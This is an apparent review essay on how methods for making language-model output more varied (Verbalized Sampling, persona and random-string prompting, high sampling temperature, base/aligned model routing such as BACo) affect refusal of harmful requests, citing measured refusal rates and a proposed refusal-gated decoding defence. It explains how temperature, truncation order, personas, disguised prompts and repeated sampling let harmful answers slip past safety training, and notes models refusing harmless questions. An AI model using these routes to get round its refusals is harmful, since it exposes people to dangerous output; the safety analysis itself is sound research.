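Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their method works as a jailbreak, a way around a model's safety training. They gave six models 353 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures whether models comply with such requests. Four of the models were commercial (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and two were open (Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1-70B). GPT-4.1 also judged whether each response was a refusal, following the benchmark's rubric. The table shows the average refusal rates beside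 the variety scores from the poem experiment.

| Prompting method | Answers per reply | Variety of poems | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | one | 11.4% | 98.22% |
| Reasoning, then an answer | one | 12.2% | 98.58% |
| One answer per turn | one | 14.9% | 98.60% |
| Plain list | several | 18.3% | 97.20% |
| Verbalized Sampling, standard | several | 21.9% | 97.45% |
| Verbalized Sampling with reasoning | several | 25.8% | 97.81% |
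| Verbalized Sampling over several turns | several | 23.2% | 97.91% |

The standard method nearly doubled the variety of poems, and its refusal rate was 0.77 percentage points below that of direct prompting. About nine of 353 responses were not refusals, compared with about six for direct prompting. The difference is smaller than the spread Zhang and colleagues report around each average, 1.22 points for direct prompting and 1.29 for the standard method.

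Still, all four methods in the table that put several answers into one reply have lower refusal rates than any of the three that ask for one answer at a time. The plain list has the lowest rate, so if the pattern is real, it comes from asking for several answers and not from the probabilities. Variety doesn't explain it either, since the version with the most varied poems had a slightly higher refusal rate than the standard one.

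The result is more reassuring because Verbalized Sampling also changes the form of the reply. The usual prompt asks for a JSON object and nothing else, so a model that obeys it cannot open with "I cannot". The models could still refuse inside the JSON object, even though safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. When the researchers asked how to start a forest fire, one model returned a set of different refusals, including a flat statement that it couldn't help, a warning that arson is illegal and dangerous, and an appeal to respect for nature.

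### What the test leaves out

The most important missing test is of prompts with a probability ceiling, which ask only for improbable answers. The refusal rates cover only the standard prompt and its two variants. In a model that refuses a request 98% of the time, the improbable answers include the ones that comply, so asking for improbable answers could reduce refusals in a way that the standard prompt does not. It might also have no such effect, because the model only writes the probabilities down and can attach a low number to an unusual refusal. Without a measurement, the 97% figure shouldn't be extended to low ceilings.

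A reply with five answers also gives the model five chances to fail to refuse, and it is unclear from the safety appendix whether the judge scored each answer or the reply as a whole. If 97.45% were the refusal rate for single answers, and the five were independent, all five would be refusals in only 88% of replies. Five separate direct requests at 98.22% would all end in refusal 91% of the time, so the gap between the methods would remain small. Failures probably cluster on a few borderline prompts, in which case both figures would be closer to the single-answer rates. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) shows that drawing varied responses to the same request can reveal failures that usually don't appear in a single response.

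The test also used plain requests, which these models refuse almost every time, leaving little room to see an effect. Prompts disguised or reworded to get past safety training would start from a lower refusal rate, so a small influence could make a larger difference. One experiment in the same paper suggests that the format can shift trained behaviour other than variety. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for deliberately wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, as training material for other models. With direct prompting, only 34% of the solutions were wrong. When the model reasoned first and then wrote a list with probabilities, 89% were wrong. These errors were harmless and the model had been asked to make them, but the method did make it easier to override a strong habit of solving problems correctly, so its effect on requests near the boundary of refusal is worth measuring.

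All 353 prompts were harmful, so the test did not measure over-refusal. A test on 300 factual questions gives some indirect evidence. The share of correct first answers was 31.0% with direct prompting and 32.9% with Verbalized Sampling, which would be unlikely if the method made models refuse harmless questions much more often. But factual questions seldom resemble harmful requests, so they are a weak test of over-refusal.

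The benchmark's rubric also rates how convincing and specific each response is, but Zhang and colleagues report only the refusal rate, so the few responses that were not refusals could have been anything from useless to dangerous. They also don't compare safety results across temperatures. They measured variety at temperatures up to 1.4, but give 0.7 as the general setting for their experiments.

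### Random strings, personas and dice

Other prompts for variety add randomness more directly. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) has the model write a random string and then use it to choose an answer. Asked to flip a fair coin, for example, a model might write twenty random characters, add up their numerical codes and answer "heads" if the total is even. Language models can do this arithmetic, although they are poor at picking heads half the time when asked outright.

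The string doesn't have to be perfectly random. Suppose that the model must choose among $M$ options, where $M$ is a prime number, and takes the remainder of the total after division by $M$. If the characters are independent, the distance between the resulting distribution and a uniform one is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the distance of the $i$-th character's remainder from uniform, on a scale from 0 to 1. With five options and $d_i = 0.25$ for every character, each extra character halves the bound, and ten characters bring it to about 0.001. (An observed set of answers adds ordinary sampling error.) In tests with five models, the method brought answers much closer to the requested distribution in nearly every case. On open-ended prompts, Misaki and Akiba found that it gave more variety than paraphrasing the prompt or raising the temperature, without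 lowering quality.

Persona prompting has the model answer as a different character each time, drawn from a large prepared set. Geng and colleagues compared it with the other methods and with Gacha Decoding, which they developed. In Gacha Decoding, the model first names the decisions that will shape its answer, such as a story's setting and narrator. For each decision in turn, the model lists options and an external random number generator picks one. The model then writes an answer that fits all the choices. Because the randomness comes from outside the model, the method still produces variety under greedy decoding.

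On open-ended chat with Claude Opus 4.8, 55 answers from Gacha Decoding covered as wide a range as 256 from plain lists. Gacha Decoding needed about 23 answers to match 256 from persona prompting, about 12 to match 256 from Verbalized Sampling, and about 7 to match 256 from a version of the random-string method that supplies the string in the prompt, which did worst. Only answers of nearly the usual quality counted, so nonsense could not raise the scores.

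The main experiments of Misaki and Akiba and of Geng and colleagues measure variety, quality and, for random strings, the match to a target distribution. They include no harmful requests, so they provide no refusal rates to compare with those for Verbalized Sampling. The Verbalized Sampling rates may not apply to these prompts, because the methods change different things. Unlike a random string, a persona has meaning that bears on whether a request is harmful. A model asked to speak as someone else may also take on that person's willingness to answer, and a large set of personas will contain some who would refuse less than the default assistant. In Gacha Decoding, the model could refuse when it plans, when it lists options or when it writes the final answer, so testing only the final answer could miss harmful material in the earlier steps.

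## Raising the sampling temperature

Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest way to get more varied text from a language model, since it changes only one number. Researchers first showed in 2023 that changing the decoding settings alone could weaken refusal in open models. Most later studies found that refusals become less reliable as the temperature rises, but their figures differ widely, and one study found the least compliance at the highest temperature it tested. A model with only two ways to begin an answer shows how that could happen.

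### Two openings

Suppose that a model can answer a harmful request with only two first tokens. One begins a refusal, the other begins a compliant answer, and the refusal's logit is 4 higher. At temperature $T$ the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_{\text{comply}}}{p_{\text{refuse}}} = e^{-4/T}$$

Greedy decoding would always produce the refusal. At temperature 1, the compliant opening is about 55 times less likely than the refusal, with a probability of 1.8%. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of that ratio, so at temperature 2 the compliant opening is about 7 times less likely, with a probability of 11.9%.

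Someone who samples several answers needs only one of them to comply. If each of $n$ independent answers complies with probability $p$, the chance that at least one complies is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table applies this formula to ten answers.

| Temperature | Probability of compliance relative to refusal | One answer complies | At least one of ten complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
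| 1 | 0.018 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 0.069 | 6.5% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.135 | 11.9% | 72% |

Truncation can cancel the effect of a higher temperature. If the system applies min-p after the temperature, with the cutoff at a tenth of the top token's probability, it removes the compliant opening at temperature 1, where the opening is 0.018 times as likely as the top token, and at temperature 1.5, where it is 0.069 times as likely. At temperature 2 the ratio is 0.135, so the compliant opening stays. The threshold is a temperature of $4/\ln 10$, or about 1.74. Below it the model in the example never complies, and just above it the model complies about 9% of the time.

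The order of temperature scaling and truncation also matters. A system that applied min-p first, to the probabilities at temperature 1, would remove the compliant opening whatever temperature it used afterwards. Top-k with $k$ of 2 or more would keep the opening at any temperature, because temperature doesn't change the ranking. One therefore can't infer much about safety from a temperature of 2 without knowing the truncation rule used with it.

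Real vocabularies also contain many tokens that make no sense at a given point. If we add 100,000 of them to the example, each with a logit 15 below the refusal's, they share about 3% of the probability at temperature 1. At temperature 2 they share 98%, and the compliant opening falls to 0.2%, compared with 1.7% at temperature 1. The model then writes mostly nonsense, and a judge would find hardly anything harmful. Setting min-p to 0.1 removes the nonsense tokens and returns the compliant opening to 11.9%. Truncation therefore makes high temperatures usable, but it also makes compliance at those temperatures a practical concern.

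### Seven models at temperatures up to 2

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured the effect on seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 prompts from three public collections, JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak. A model should refuse 1,300 of them and answer the other 1,350, some of which sound harmful but aren't. None of the harmful requests were disguised to get past safety training.

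Each model answered every prompt once with greedy decoding, then ten times at each of three temperatures (1, 1.5 and 2), using ten random seeds. Answers were cut off at 128 tokens, and reasoning before answering was switched off in models capable of it. The votes of three classifiers determined whether each answer was a refusal. A separate detector flagged repetitive or garbled text, which counted as neither a refusal nor compliance.

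The main measure is the percentage of prompts a model refused under greedy decoding that it still refuses, coherently, when it samples. At temperature 2, this averaged 91.9%, ranging from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench.

The loss of about one refusal in twelve is for a single answer, and the risk grows with repeated sampling. The next table gives the share of refused prompts for which at least one of ten answers was a coherent non-refusal. The last column gives this share with the remedy Howard and colleagues propose.

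| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

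In most models, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 roughly doubled the share of refused prompts that got at least one non-refusal in ten answers. In Llama, it multiplied the share by five. But in six of the seven models, the share was already between 7% and 17% at temperature 1, so part of the risk comes from sampling more than once.

These shares are lower than the 72% in the two-opening example because models don't lean towards refusal equally strongly on every prompt. When Qwen2.5 answered harmful prompts at temperature 2 that it had refused under greedy decoding, 6.2% of its answers were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had the same risk, about 47% of prompts would produce at least one non-refusal in ten answers. The observed share was about half that, so the failures cluster on a minority of prompts where the model leans only slightly towards refusal.

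A non-refusal may be harmless because the prompt itself was harmless. The refusal rates that Howard and colleagues give for harmful and harmless prompts imply that about 11% of all greedy refusals were of harmless requests. When sampling turns one of those refusals into an answer, the model has improved. A model may also respond to a harmful request with something vague or useless. The researchers examined 31 prompts for which greedy decoding began as if complying and then declined. At temperature 2, 104 of 310 samples for these prompts were coherent non-refusals, but only 31 were harmful.

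They also checked prompts for which the greedy answer was neither a refusal nor harmful. At temperature 2, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the samples for these prompts were harmful, depending on the model. A model at high temperature seldom gives a harmful answer to a prompt it would otherwise have answered harmlessly, so the main danger is with prompts it would have refused.

Raising the temperature also makes the wording of models' refusals more varied. Under greedy decoding, 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I". On the harmful prompts from all three collections that it refused under greedy decoding, the share of its samples that opened with a stock refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2. The share that the classifiers accepted as refusals of any kind fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%. A study that counted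 refusals by looking for stock phrases would therefore have reported a drop of 25 percentage points instead of about 3.

Howard and colleagues do not report how much variety the higher temperatures added to answers that weren't refusals, so readers can't weigh the loss in safety against the gain in variety.

### How the refusal gate works

The remedy, refusal-gated decoding, relies on safety training acting mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. If a model is going to refuse, the refusal is usually clear after a few tokens of greedy decoding.

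The system processes the prompt once and keeps the intermediate results. It then starts a greedy answer and, after each token, compares the text so far with a list of refusal openings. The text matches if it begins with one of the openings or could still become one, as "I" could become "I cannot". Once the text stops matching, the system discards it and samples an answer to the original prompt at the chosen temperature. For prompts the model would answer anyway, the check adds between one and three tokens on average. If the text still matches when the greedy answer is complete, the user receives that answer, which is a refusal.

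The system keeps nothing from the discarded text, so every prompt it sends on to sampling gets exactly the same distribution of answers as it would without the gate. Methods that push each token towards safety can't guarantee this.

Howard and colleagues built the list from a standard set of refusal phrases, a few they wrote by hand, and openings from each model's refusals of separate prompts. They added an opening only if at least 98% of the answers that began with it were refusals.

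The gate raised the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. For prompts that the model doesn't refuse, the gate increased the median response time by 2.2% to 4.3%. Writing out a complete greedy answer before deciding would preserve about as many refusals but nearly double the response time.

A second, faster version trains a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. It uses the greedy check only when the classifier is unsure, which cuts the extra time to 0.5% or less. The classifier scored at least 0.992 out of 1 at predicting greedy refusals in all seven models. So in these models the tendency to refuse is already present when the answer begins, but random sampling at a high temperature can still produce an answer that complies.

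Most of the gate's remaining failures come from refusals with unexpected openings. Qwen2.5 had the most. About 20% of its greedy refusals didn't match the list, so the system sampled a new answer, and about a fifth of those new answers were not refusals. Across the models, the refusals that the list missed mostly began by changing the subject, objecting to the request without declining it, or declining in other words, and few began by complying.

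The gate also preserves the mistakes a model makes under greedy decoding. When greedy decoding refuses a harmless question, the gate forces sampling to refuse it too, which lowered the share of harmless prompts that the models answered by 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt collection. Nor does the gate block harmful requests that greedy decoding answers. A prompt that triggers the gate gets the same refusal on every attempt, so refusals lose the variety that sampling gave them.

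The alternatives to the gate that they tested reduced variety more or made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Two methods that screen the prompt for harm preserved a similar share of refusals, but they used greedy decoding for up to 77% of the JailbreakBench prompts that a model would have answered, which removes the variety that the high temperature was meant to add. SafeDecoding, which steers the first two tokens towards a safety-trained model, made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 93.4% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 75.7% with the gate. But the model answered only 33.9% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts, compared with 86.4% with the gate.

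### When the same prompt gets different labels

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested whether a model responds the same way each time it receives the same harmful prompt. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 and five random seeds at each, which gave 20 answers per prompt from each model. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. In the comparison of all four models, the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku.

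The stability index of a prompt is the share of its answers that have the most common label:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\,n_{\text{partial}},\,n_{\text{comply}})}{20}$$

A prompt with 16 refusals and 4 partial answers scores 0.8, and a prompt with 20 identical labels scores 1. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8. He also reports a flip rate, the share of prompts whose 20 labels are not all the same.

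The flip rate averaged 24.9% and ranged from 18.4% for Gemma-3-12B to 27.7% for Qwen3-8B. To separate the effects of seed and temperature, he repeated the calculation on the five answers at each temperature. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, and the stability index fell from 0.977 to 0.942.

Even at temperature 0, which should make a model's answers repeatable, small differences in the order of a graphics processor's arithmetic can change which of two closely ranked tokens the model picks. Llama-3.1-8B produced identical text under all five seeds for 73% of prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B for only 18%. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels to 9 of the 154 Qwen2.5 prompts whose five answers were identical. Some of the instability at every temperature therefore comes from sources other than sampling, but these sources alone don't explain why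 it grows with temperature.

Flips also include changes between refusing and giving a partial answer, one that helps a little with many warnings, so a flip doesn't always mean that the model went from refusing to fully complying. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Much of the remaining instability comes from requests where it is unclear whether the model should refuse. Requests for copyrighted text had an average stability index of 0.57, and 89% of them were unstable. Requests about self-harm averaged 0.99, and none was unstable.

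The same caution applies to an estimate of how quickly repeated attempts succeed. It covers only the 454 of 3,504 model-prompt pairs in which at least one of the 20 answers complied. For these pairs, the median expected number of tries before the first full compliance was 2, which means that in half of them the model complied about every other time or more often. In most of these pairs the model did not consistently comply or refuse, so the estimate is a poor guide to how long a firm refusal would last.

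The oddest result is that compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature, 1. Larsen suggests that sampling at this temperature may have produced less coherent answers that didn't engage with the request. The 100,000 nonsense tokens in the earlier example make answers incoherent in this way, and Larsen used no truncation, so his models could sample any token in their vocabulary. However, he didn't measure coherence, and temperature 1 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, which is much milder than the temperature of 2 at which the example breaks down.

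Another possible explanation doesn't depend on incoherent text. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities of two competing openings closer together, whichever is more likely. If the compliant opening leads by 4 instead of trailing by 4, its probability falls from 98.2% at temperature 1 to 88.1% at temperature 2. Average compliance can therefore fall at a higher temperature if the prompts include many requests the model tends to grant, such as requests for copyrighted text, even as its firm refusals become less reliable. Larsen's averages don't show which explanation is right, and both may contribute.

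### Reasoning models

Reasoning models produce more text that could be unsafe. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of these models on harmful requests and on disguised requests from WildJailbreak. They judged the thinking and the final answer together, so a response could count as unsafe even if it ended in a refusal.

They sampled five responses per prompt and reported Safe@1, the average share of safe responses, and Safe@K, the share of prompts for which all five were safe. On a set of 60 harmful requests, the full-size DeepSeek-R1, sampled at a temperature of 1, scored 93.7% on Safe@1 and 78.3% on Safe@K. A distilled version with 70 billion parameters, sampled at 0.6, scored 60.0% and 33.3%. About one in sixteen of the full-size model's responses was unsafe, but five attempts were enough to get an unsafe response to more than one in five requests, which Safe@1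 alone doesn't show.

Jiang and colleagues found that two of the smaller distilled models became less safe as the temperature rose. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Safe@K dropped from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature increased to 1.2. Changing the top-p and top-k cutoffs made little difference.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PreSafe, a later training method that has the model decide whether to refuse before it starts to think. At the paper's usual temperature of 0.6, PreSafe cut the share of disguised WildJailbreak requests that a 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse from 64.4% to 18.8%. When the researchers varied the decoding settings on two PreSafe-trained models, failures on WildJailbreak rose sharply once the temperature passed 0.8. Raising top-p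 and top-k also increased failures, but by less.

So a model can learn to refuse much more often and still become less safe at a high temperature. Chen and colleagues did not run the same test on the untrained versions, so it is unclear whether the training made the models more or less sensitive to temperature. The result still fits the two-opening example. Moving the decision to the start of the response gives it more influence over what follows, but the model still has to sample those first tokens.

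A high temperature may cause more failures when the model thinks for longer. In untreated models, Chen and colleagues found that failures generally became rarer as they shortened the thinking, and were rarest when they switched it off. A long chain of thought at a high temperature contains hundreds or thousands of randomly sampled tokens, any of which might lead away from a refusal. But neither group varied length and temperature together, so this is a guess.

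Both studies took their WildJailbreak requests from the disguised part of that collection, whereas Howard and colleagues took theirs from the plain part. The two parts share a name but differ greatly in difficulty. A disguise narrows the gap between the probabilities of refusing and complying before the temperature has any effect, so a smaller increase in temperature is enough to overcome it.

### Why the same model can look safe or unsafe

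Larsen tested two of the same models as Howard and colleagues but got very different results at temperature 1.

| Model | Prompts with mixed labels in five answers (Larsen) | Refused prompts with a non-refusal in ten answers (Howard and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8% | 17.2% |

Llama was the least stable of Larsen's four models at this temperature but the most reliable of the seven in the other study, so the two studies lead to opposite conclusions about which model family resists temperature better.

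Truncation is one likely reason. Larsen used none, while Howard and colleagues gave six of their models the truncation settings that the developers ship or recommend. Llama's default, top-p at 0.9, produced garbled text in 70.5% of answers at temperature 1.5 and in practically all of them at temperature 2. They therefore switched Llama to p-less sampling, which adapts its cutoff to the token probabilities and needs no setting. With the default, Llama could have looked like either the safest or the least safe model at temperature 2, depending on whether they counted harmful answers or refusals.

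But truncation cannot explain all the differences between models, because the three Gemma models ran with the same settings and their results still ranged from 14.5% to 38.2% at temperature 2. Size doesn't explain the differences either. The largest Gemma was the most reliable of the three, but Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters lost more refusals than Qwen3.5 with 9 billion. Part of Qwen3.8's low survival rate reflects a loss of coherence, because garbled answers count as lost refusals. It wrote more garbled text than the other models, up to 7% of its answers in one group of prompts.

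The measured effect also depends on the choice of prompts. A study that tests only prompts the model refuses under greedy decoding can only find a decrease in refusals, because the refusal rate starts at 100%. Sampling also makes the model refuse some prompts it complied with under greedy decoding, and a refusal rate over all harmful prompts includes both changes. On the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, this overall rate fell by between 1.2 and 9.6 percentage points from greedy decoding to temperature 2. On XSTest, Gemma-4-E2B refused slightly more of the harmful prompts at temperature 2 (85.1%) than under greedy decoding (83.5%).

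The overall rate is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many harmful requests get through in ordinary use. It is a poor measure of the risk from someone who keeps asking until the model complies, because that person can ignore any new refusals and use a single harmful answer. The share of prompts with at least one failure in ten responses is closer to that risk, and it rose in every model with every increase in temperature.

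At a high temperature, a single answer per prompt gives an unreliable estimate of either figure. For Llama, Larsen found that the label of one greedy answer matched the majority label of five answers for 98.7% of prompts. At temperature 1 the agreement was 90.3%, so testing with one answer instead of five would have changed the label for about one prompt in ten.

### Which providers still allow it

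Several providers of leading models no longer let users choose a temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error. For the previous version, the *Claude Fable 5.1* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, says that temperature must be 1 or unset, top-p must be 0.99 or unset, and top-k is not available.

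The Chinese company Moonshot AI says that users cannot change the temperature of its Kimi K2.6 model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature setting only when reasoning was switched off, and according to the vendor EvoLink, GPT-6 Astra rejects the setting altogether.

Users of these models who want more variety can no longer raise the temperature and have to rely on the prompt instead. The measurements above matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can run with any settings. All the models studied by Larsen and by Howard and colleagues are open-weight.

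A model still samples its answers at random when the temperature is fixed at 1. In the two-opening example, ten answers at that temperature have a 17% chance of including at least one that complies. A provider that wants to limit this risk also has to consider how many times a user can send the same request.

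## Letting the base model choose some of the words

A high temperature makes all unlikely tokens more probable, whether or not they make sense. A base model is a more selective source of variety because it has not gone through the post-training that narrowed the aligned model's answers. Several decoding methods therefore run both models at once and take some of the words, or some of the probability, from the base model. But the base model also has not been trained to refuse, so these methods may weaken refusals as they restore variety.

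### How BACo picks a model for each word

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced BACo, a method meant to produce answers as varied as a base model's and as good as an aligned model's, in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, presented at the ICML conference. They first compared the base and aligned versions of Llama-3-8B by having each answer a set of open-ended prompts ten times. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. On average, the base model's ten answers fell into 8.13 clusters of equivalent answers, and the aligned model's into only 2.58. The average quality score, assigned by a separate reward model, was 1.28 for the base model's answers and 7.62 for the aligned model's.

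Both models read the prompt and the answer so far, and each computes its probabilities for the next token. A simple rule called a router then picks one of the two models, and that model samples the token:

$$P(y_t) = w\,P_{\text{base}}(y_t) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t), \qquad w \in \{0,1\}$$

Since $w$ is always 0 or 1, every token comes entirely from one model.

Some routers look at how sure the base model is. The probability rule picks the base model when its most probable token falls below a threshold:

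$$\max_{y} P_{\text{base}}(y) < \gamma$$

The entropy rule uses the base model when the entropy of its prediction, $-\sum_y P_{\text{base}}(y)\log P_{\text{base}}(y)$, is above a threshold. Both rules are based on the idea that uncertainty is a sign that the text could reasonably continue in several ways. Under the probability rule, the base model chooses more of the words when γ is larger, so a user can adjust γ much like a temperature.

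Other routers choose the model based on the kind of word that comes next. One uses the aligned model for punctuation and formatting, and another uses it for function words such as "and" and "if". These rules keep the base model from disrupting the style and layout of an answer. The best router in the tests applied the punctuation rule first and used the probability rule for everything else.

Suppose the prompt is "Name one reputed job" and the answer so far is "One reputed job is a". The base model might spread its probability over dozens of occupations, with none above 10%. If γ is 0.2, the router lets the base model choose the occupation. The aligned model can take over again once the next word is more predictable. In the samples Wang and colleagues print for this prompt, seven of the aligned model's ten answers named a data scientist and the other three a pilot. BACo's answers included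 a doctor, a police officer, an art conservator and a cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant. The base model on its own often wrote quiz questions or long lists instead of answering.

Switching between models can disrupt the text, so the algorithm has safeguards. The aligned model always writes the first token, because early tokens strongly affect the rest of the answer. The router can switch models only at the end of a word, since the two models may split words into tokens differently. The answer can end only when the aligned model ranks the end-of-text token first. If the base model produces that token earlier, the system draws another. Even so, some answers stop too soon when γ is high, including one attempt at a joke that consisted only of "Here's one for ya."

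### How much variety BACo adds

The main tests paired Llama-3-8B and Olmo2-7B each with its aligned version, on three kinds of task. NoveltyBench has short prompts with many good answers, WildChat has more complex user requests, and Narrative-Discourse has film synopses for the model to continue. The competing methods included using each model alone at various temperatures, paraphrasing the prompt, asking for several answers in one conversation, and averaging the predictions of the base and aligned models.

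Wang and colleagues report a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality over the strongest competing methods that need no training. They paired each of 11 measures of diversity with each of 2 measures of quality, and for each pair plotted how much diversity each method reached at each level of quality. They scaled the axes to run from 0 to 1 and computed the area under each curve, which they call coverage. BACo's best routers had an average coverage of 0.403 across all pairs and tasks, compared with 0.261 for Nudging, the best competing method, and 0.186 for the aligned model alone.

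BACo's advantage was smaller in some settings. With Olmo2, Nudging had higher coverage than BACo's best router (0.281 against 0.236). On the film synopses, the aligned model at various temperatures supplied 44% of the best available combinations of diversity and quality, while BACo supplied only 20%.

Four people also compared BACo with the aligned model. They found BACo's answers more varied for 79% of NoveltyBench prompts and 64% of WildChat prompts, and rated them higher for quality. But Wang and colleagues had tuned both systems to similar automatic quality scores, which meant running the aligned model at a high temperature. In one of the paper's examples, the temperature was 1.45, and two of the aligned model's three emails ended in gibberish. The ratings therefore show that BACo is a better way to get variety than raising the temperature, but not that it writes better than the aligned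 model at ordinary settings.

The choice of router made little difference to coverage on NoveltyBench. Picking a model at random for each word gave a coverage of 0.451, compared with 0.474 for the best router, although the random router did worse on measures of meaning. Replacing the base model with a second aligned model reduced coverage to 0.014. So most of the added variety comes from using a model without post-training, and trying to make BACo safer by pairing two models that both refuse would remove most of that variety.

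BACo also needs the weights of both versions and roughly twice the memory. In a timing test, one answer took 22.9 seconds with BACo and 9.8 seconds with the aligned model alone.

### The argument about safety

Wang and colleagues prefer decoding to training partly because of safety. They argue that training a model for diversity changes its output distribution, which can make it less safe and helpful, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusal. That evidence concerns changes to weights, but their argument about the output distribution applies equally to BACo. Whenever the router picks the base model, the next word comes from a model with no safety training. On a harmful request, this could change the output distribution much more than fine-tuning on a set of stories would.

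Because BACo doesn't change the weights, an operator can use it only for fiction or brainstorming, and switching it off restores the original aligned model exactly. But this doesn't protect anyone while BACo is running.

Wang and colleagues did not test BACo on harmful requests. Besides the three main tasks, they tested it on formatting instructions, school mathematics and conversations of several turns, and measured repetition in open-ended chat. None of these tests measures refusal or the harmfulness of answers. In their impact statement, they acknowledge that more diversity might amplify harmful output, and they recommend the usual content filters. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of BACo's developers, has a chapter on the method, which lists no safety evaluation either. BACo's effect on refusal is therefore unknown and can only be predicted from how it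 combines the models.

### Averaging, geometric mixing and routing

Suppose an aligned model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.99 and its base model with probability 0.20. For simplicity, assume that a single token determines whether a model refuses or complies.

Giving the two models equal weight in an ordinary average yields

$$\frac{0.99+0.20}{2} = 0.595$$

A geometric mixture multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to one:

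$$\frac{\sqrt{0.99\times 0.20}}{\sqrt{0.99\times 0.20}+\sqrt{0.01\times 0.80}} \approx 0.83$$

With a router, the probability is 0.99 if it picks the aligned model and 0.20 if it picks the base model. If it picks either model with equal chance, the overall probability is again 0.595, because picking a model this way and then sampling from it is the same as sampling from the average of their distributions.

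The methods differ more when the aligned model refuses more firmly. The table keeps the base model at 20%.

| Aligned model refuses | Equal average | Equal geometric mixture | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 60% | 90% or 20% |
| 99% | 59.5% | 83% | 99% or 20% |
| 99.99% | 60% | 98% | 99.99% or 20% |

With equal weights, the average refusal rate can't exceed 60%, however reliable the aligned model is, because half of the result comes from the base model. In the geometric mixture, a very low probability of complying in one model sharply lowers the combined probability of complying, so stronger safety training still helps. If the aligned model refuses 99% of the time, it needs a weight of about 72% in a geometric mixture to reach a 95% refusal rate, compared with about 95% in an ordinary average.

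With a router, safety depends on which model writes the words that determine whether the answer refuses or complies. The base model could remove a refusal by writing only a tenth of the answer if that tenth includes those words, but the refusal could survive even when the base model writes nine-tenths if the aligned model writes the opening.

### Who writes the opening

If alignment is shallow, most refusals should survive when the aligned model writes a complete refusal opening and the base model writes the rest. Qi and colleagues found that the pretrained Llama-2-7B seldom gave harmful answers after such an opening. Its harmfulness rate was 14.4% after "I apologize" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot", so a few more words from the aligned model can make a considerable difference.

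BACo guarantees only that the aligned model writes the first token. In a refusal, that token is often "I", which could also begin "I recommend". The router then chooses which model writes the next word. In all three of BACo's main tasks, the base model contributed most at the start of an answer and less as the answer went on. If harmful requests follow the same pattern, the base model has the most influence where safety training has its strongest effect.

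*Nudging* (2024), the source of BACo's first-token rule, gives another reason for concern. In its method, the base model writes most of the answer, and a small aligned model supplies the next words whenever the probability of the base model's top token falls below a threshold. This works because base models tend to be uncertain where they disagree with aligned models. With the aligned model supplying only about 10% of the tokens, the base model performed about as well as its own aligned version. BACo's probability rule does the opposite and gives the uncertain words to the base model. On a harmful request, the words on which the models disagree probably include the ones that decide whether the model refuses.

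A low threshold might still protect refusals. If γ is 0.2 and the base model gives "cannot" a 30% chance after "I", the router picks the aligned model, which is likely to continue the refusal. Once the answer reads "I cannot", the base model predicts the following words more confidently, so the aligned model writes more of them. At a γ of 0.6, the base model would choose the word after "I". The effect on safety could therefore vary a lot with γ, and a useful test would measure harmful answers at several values.

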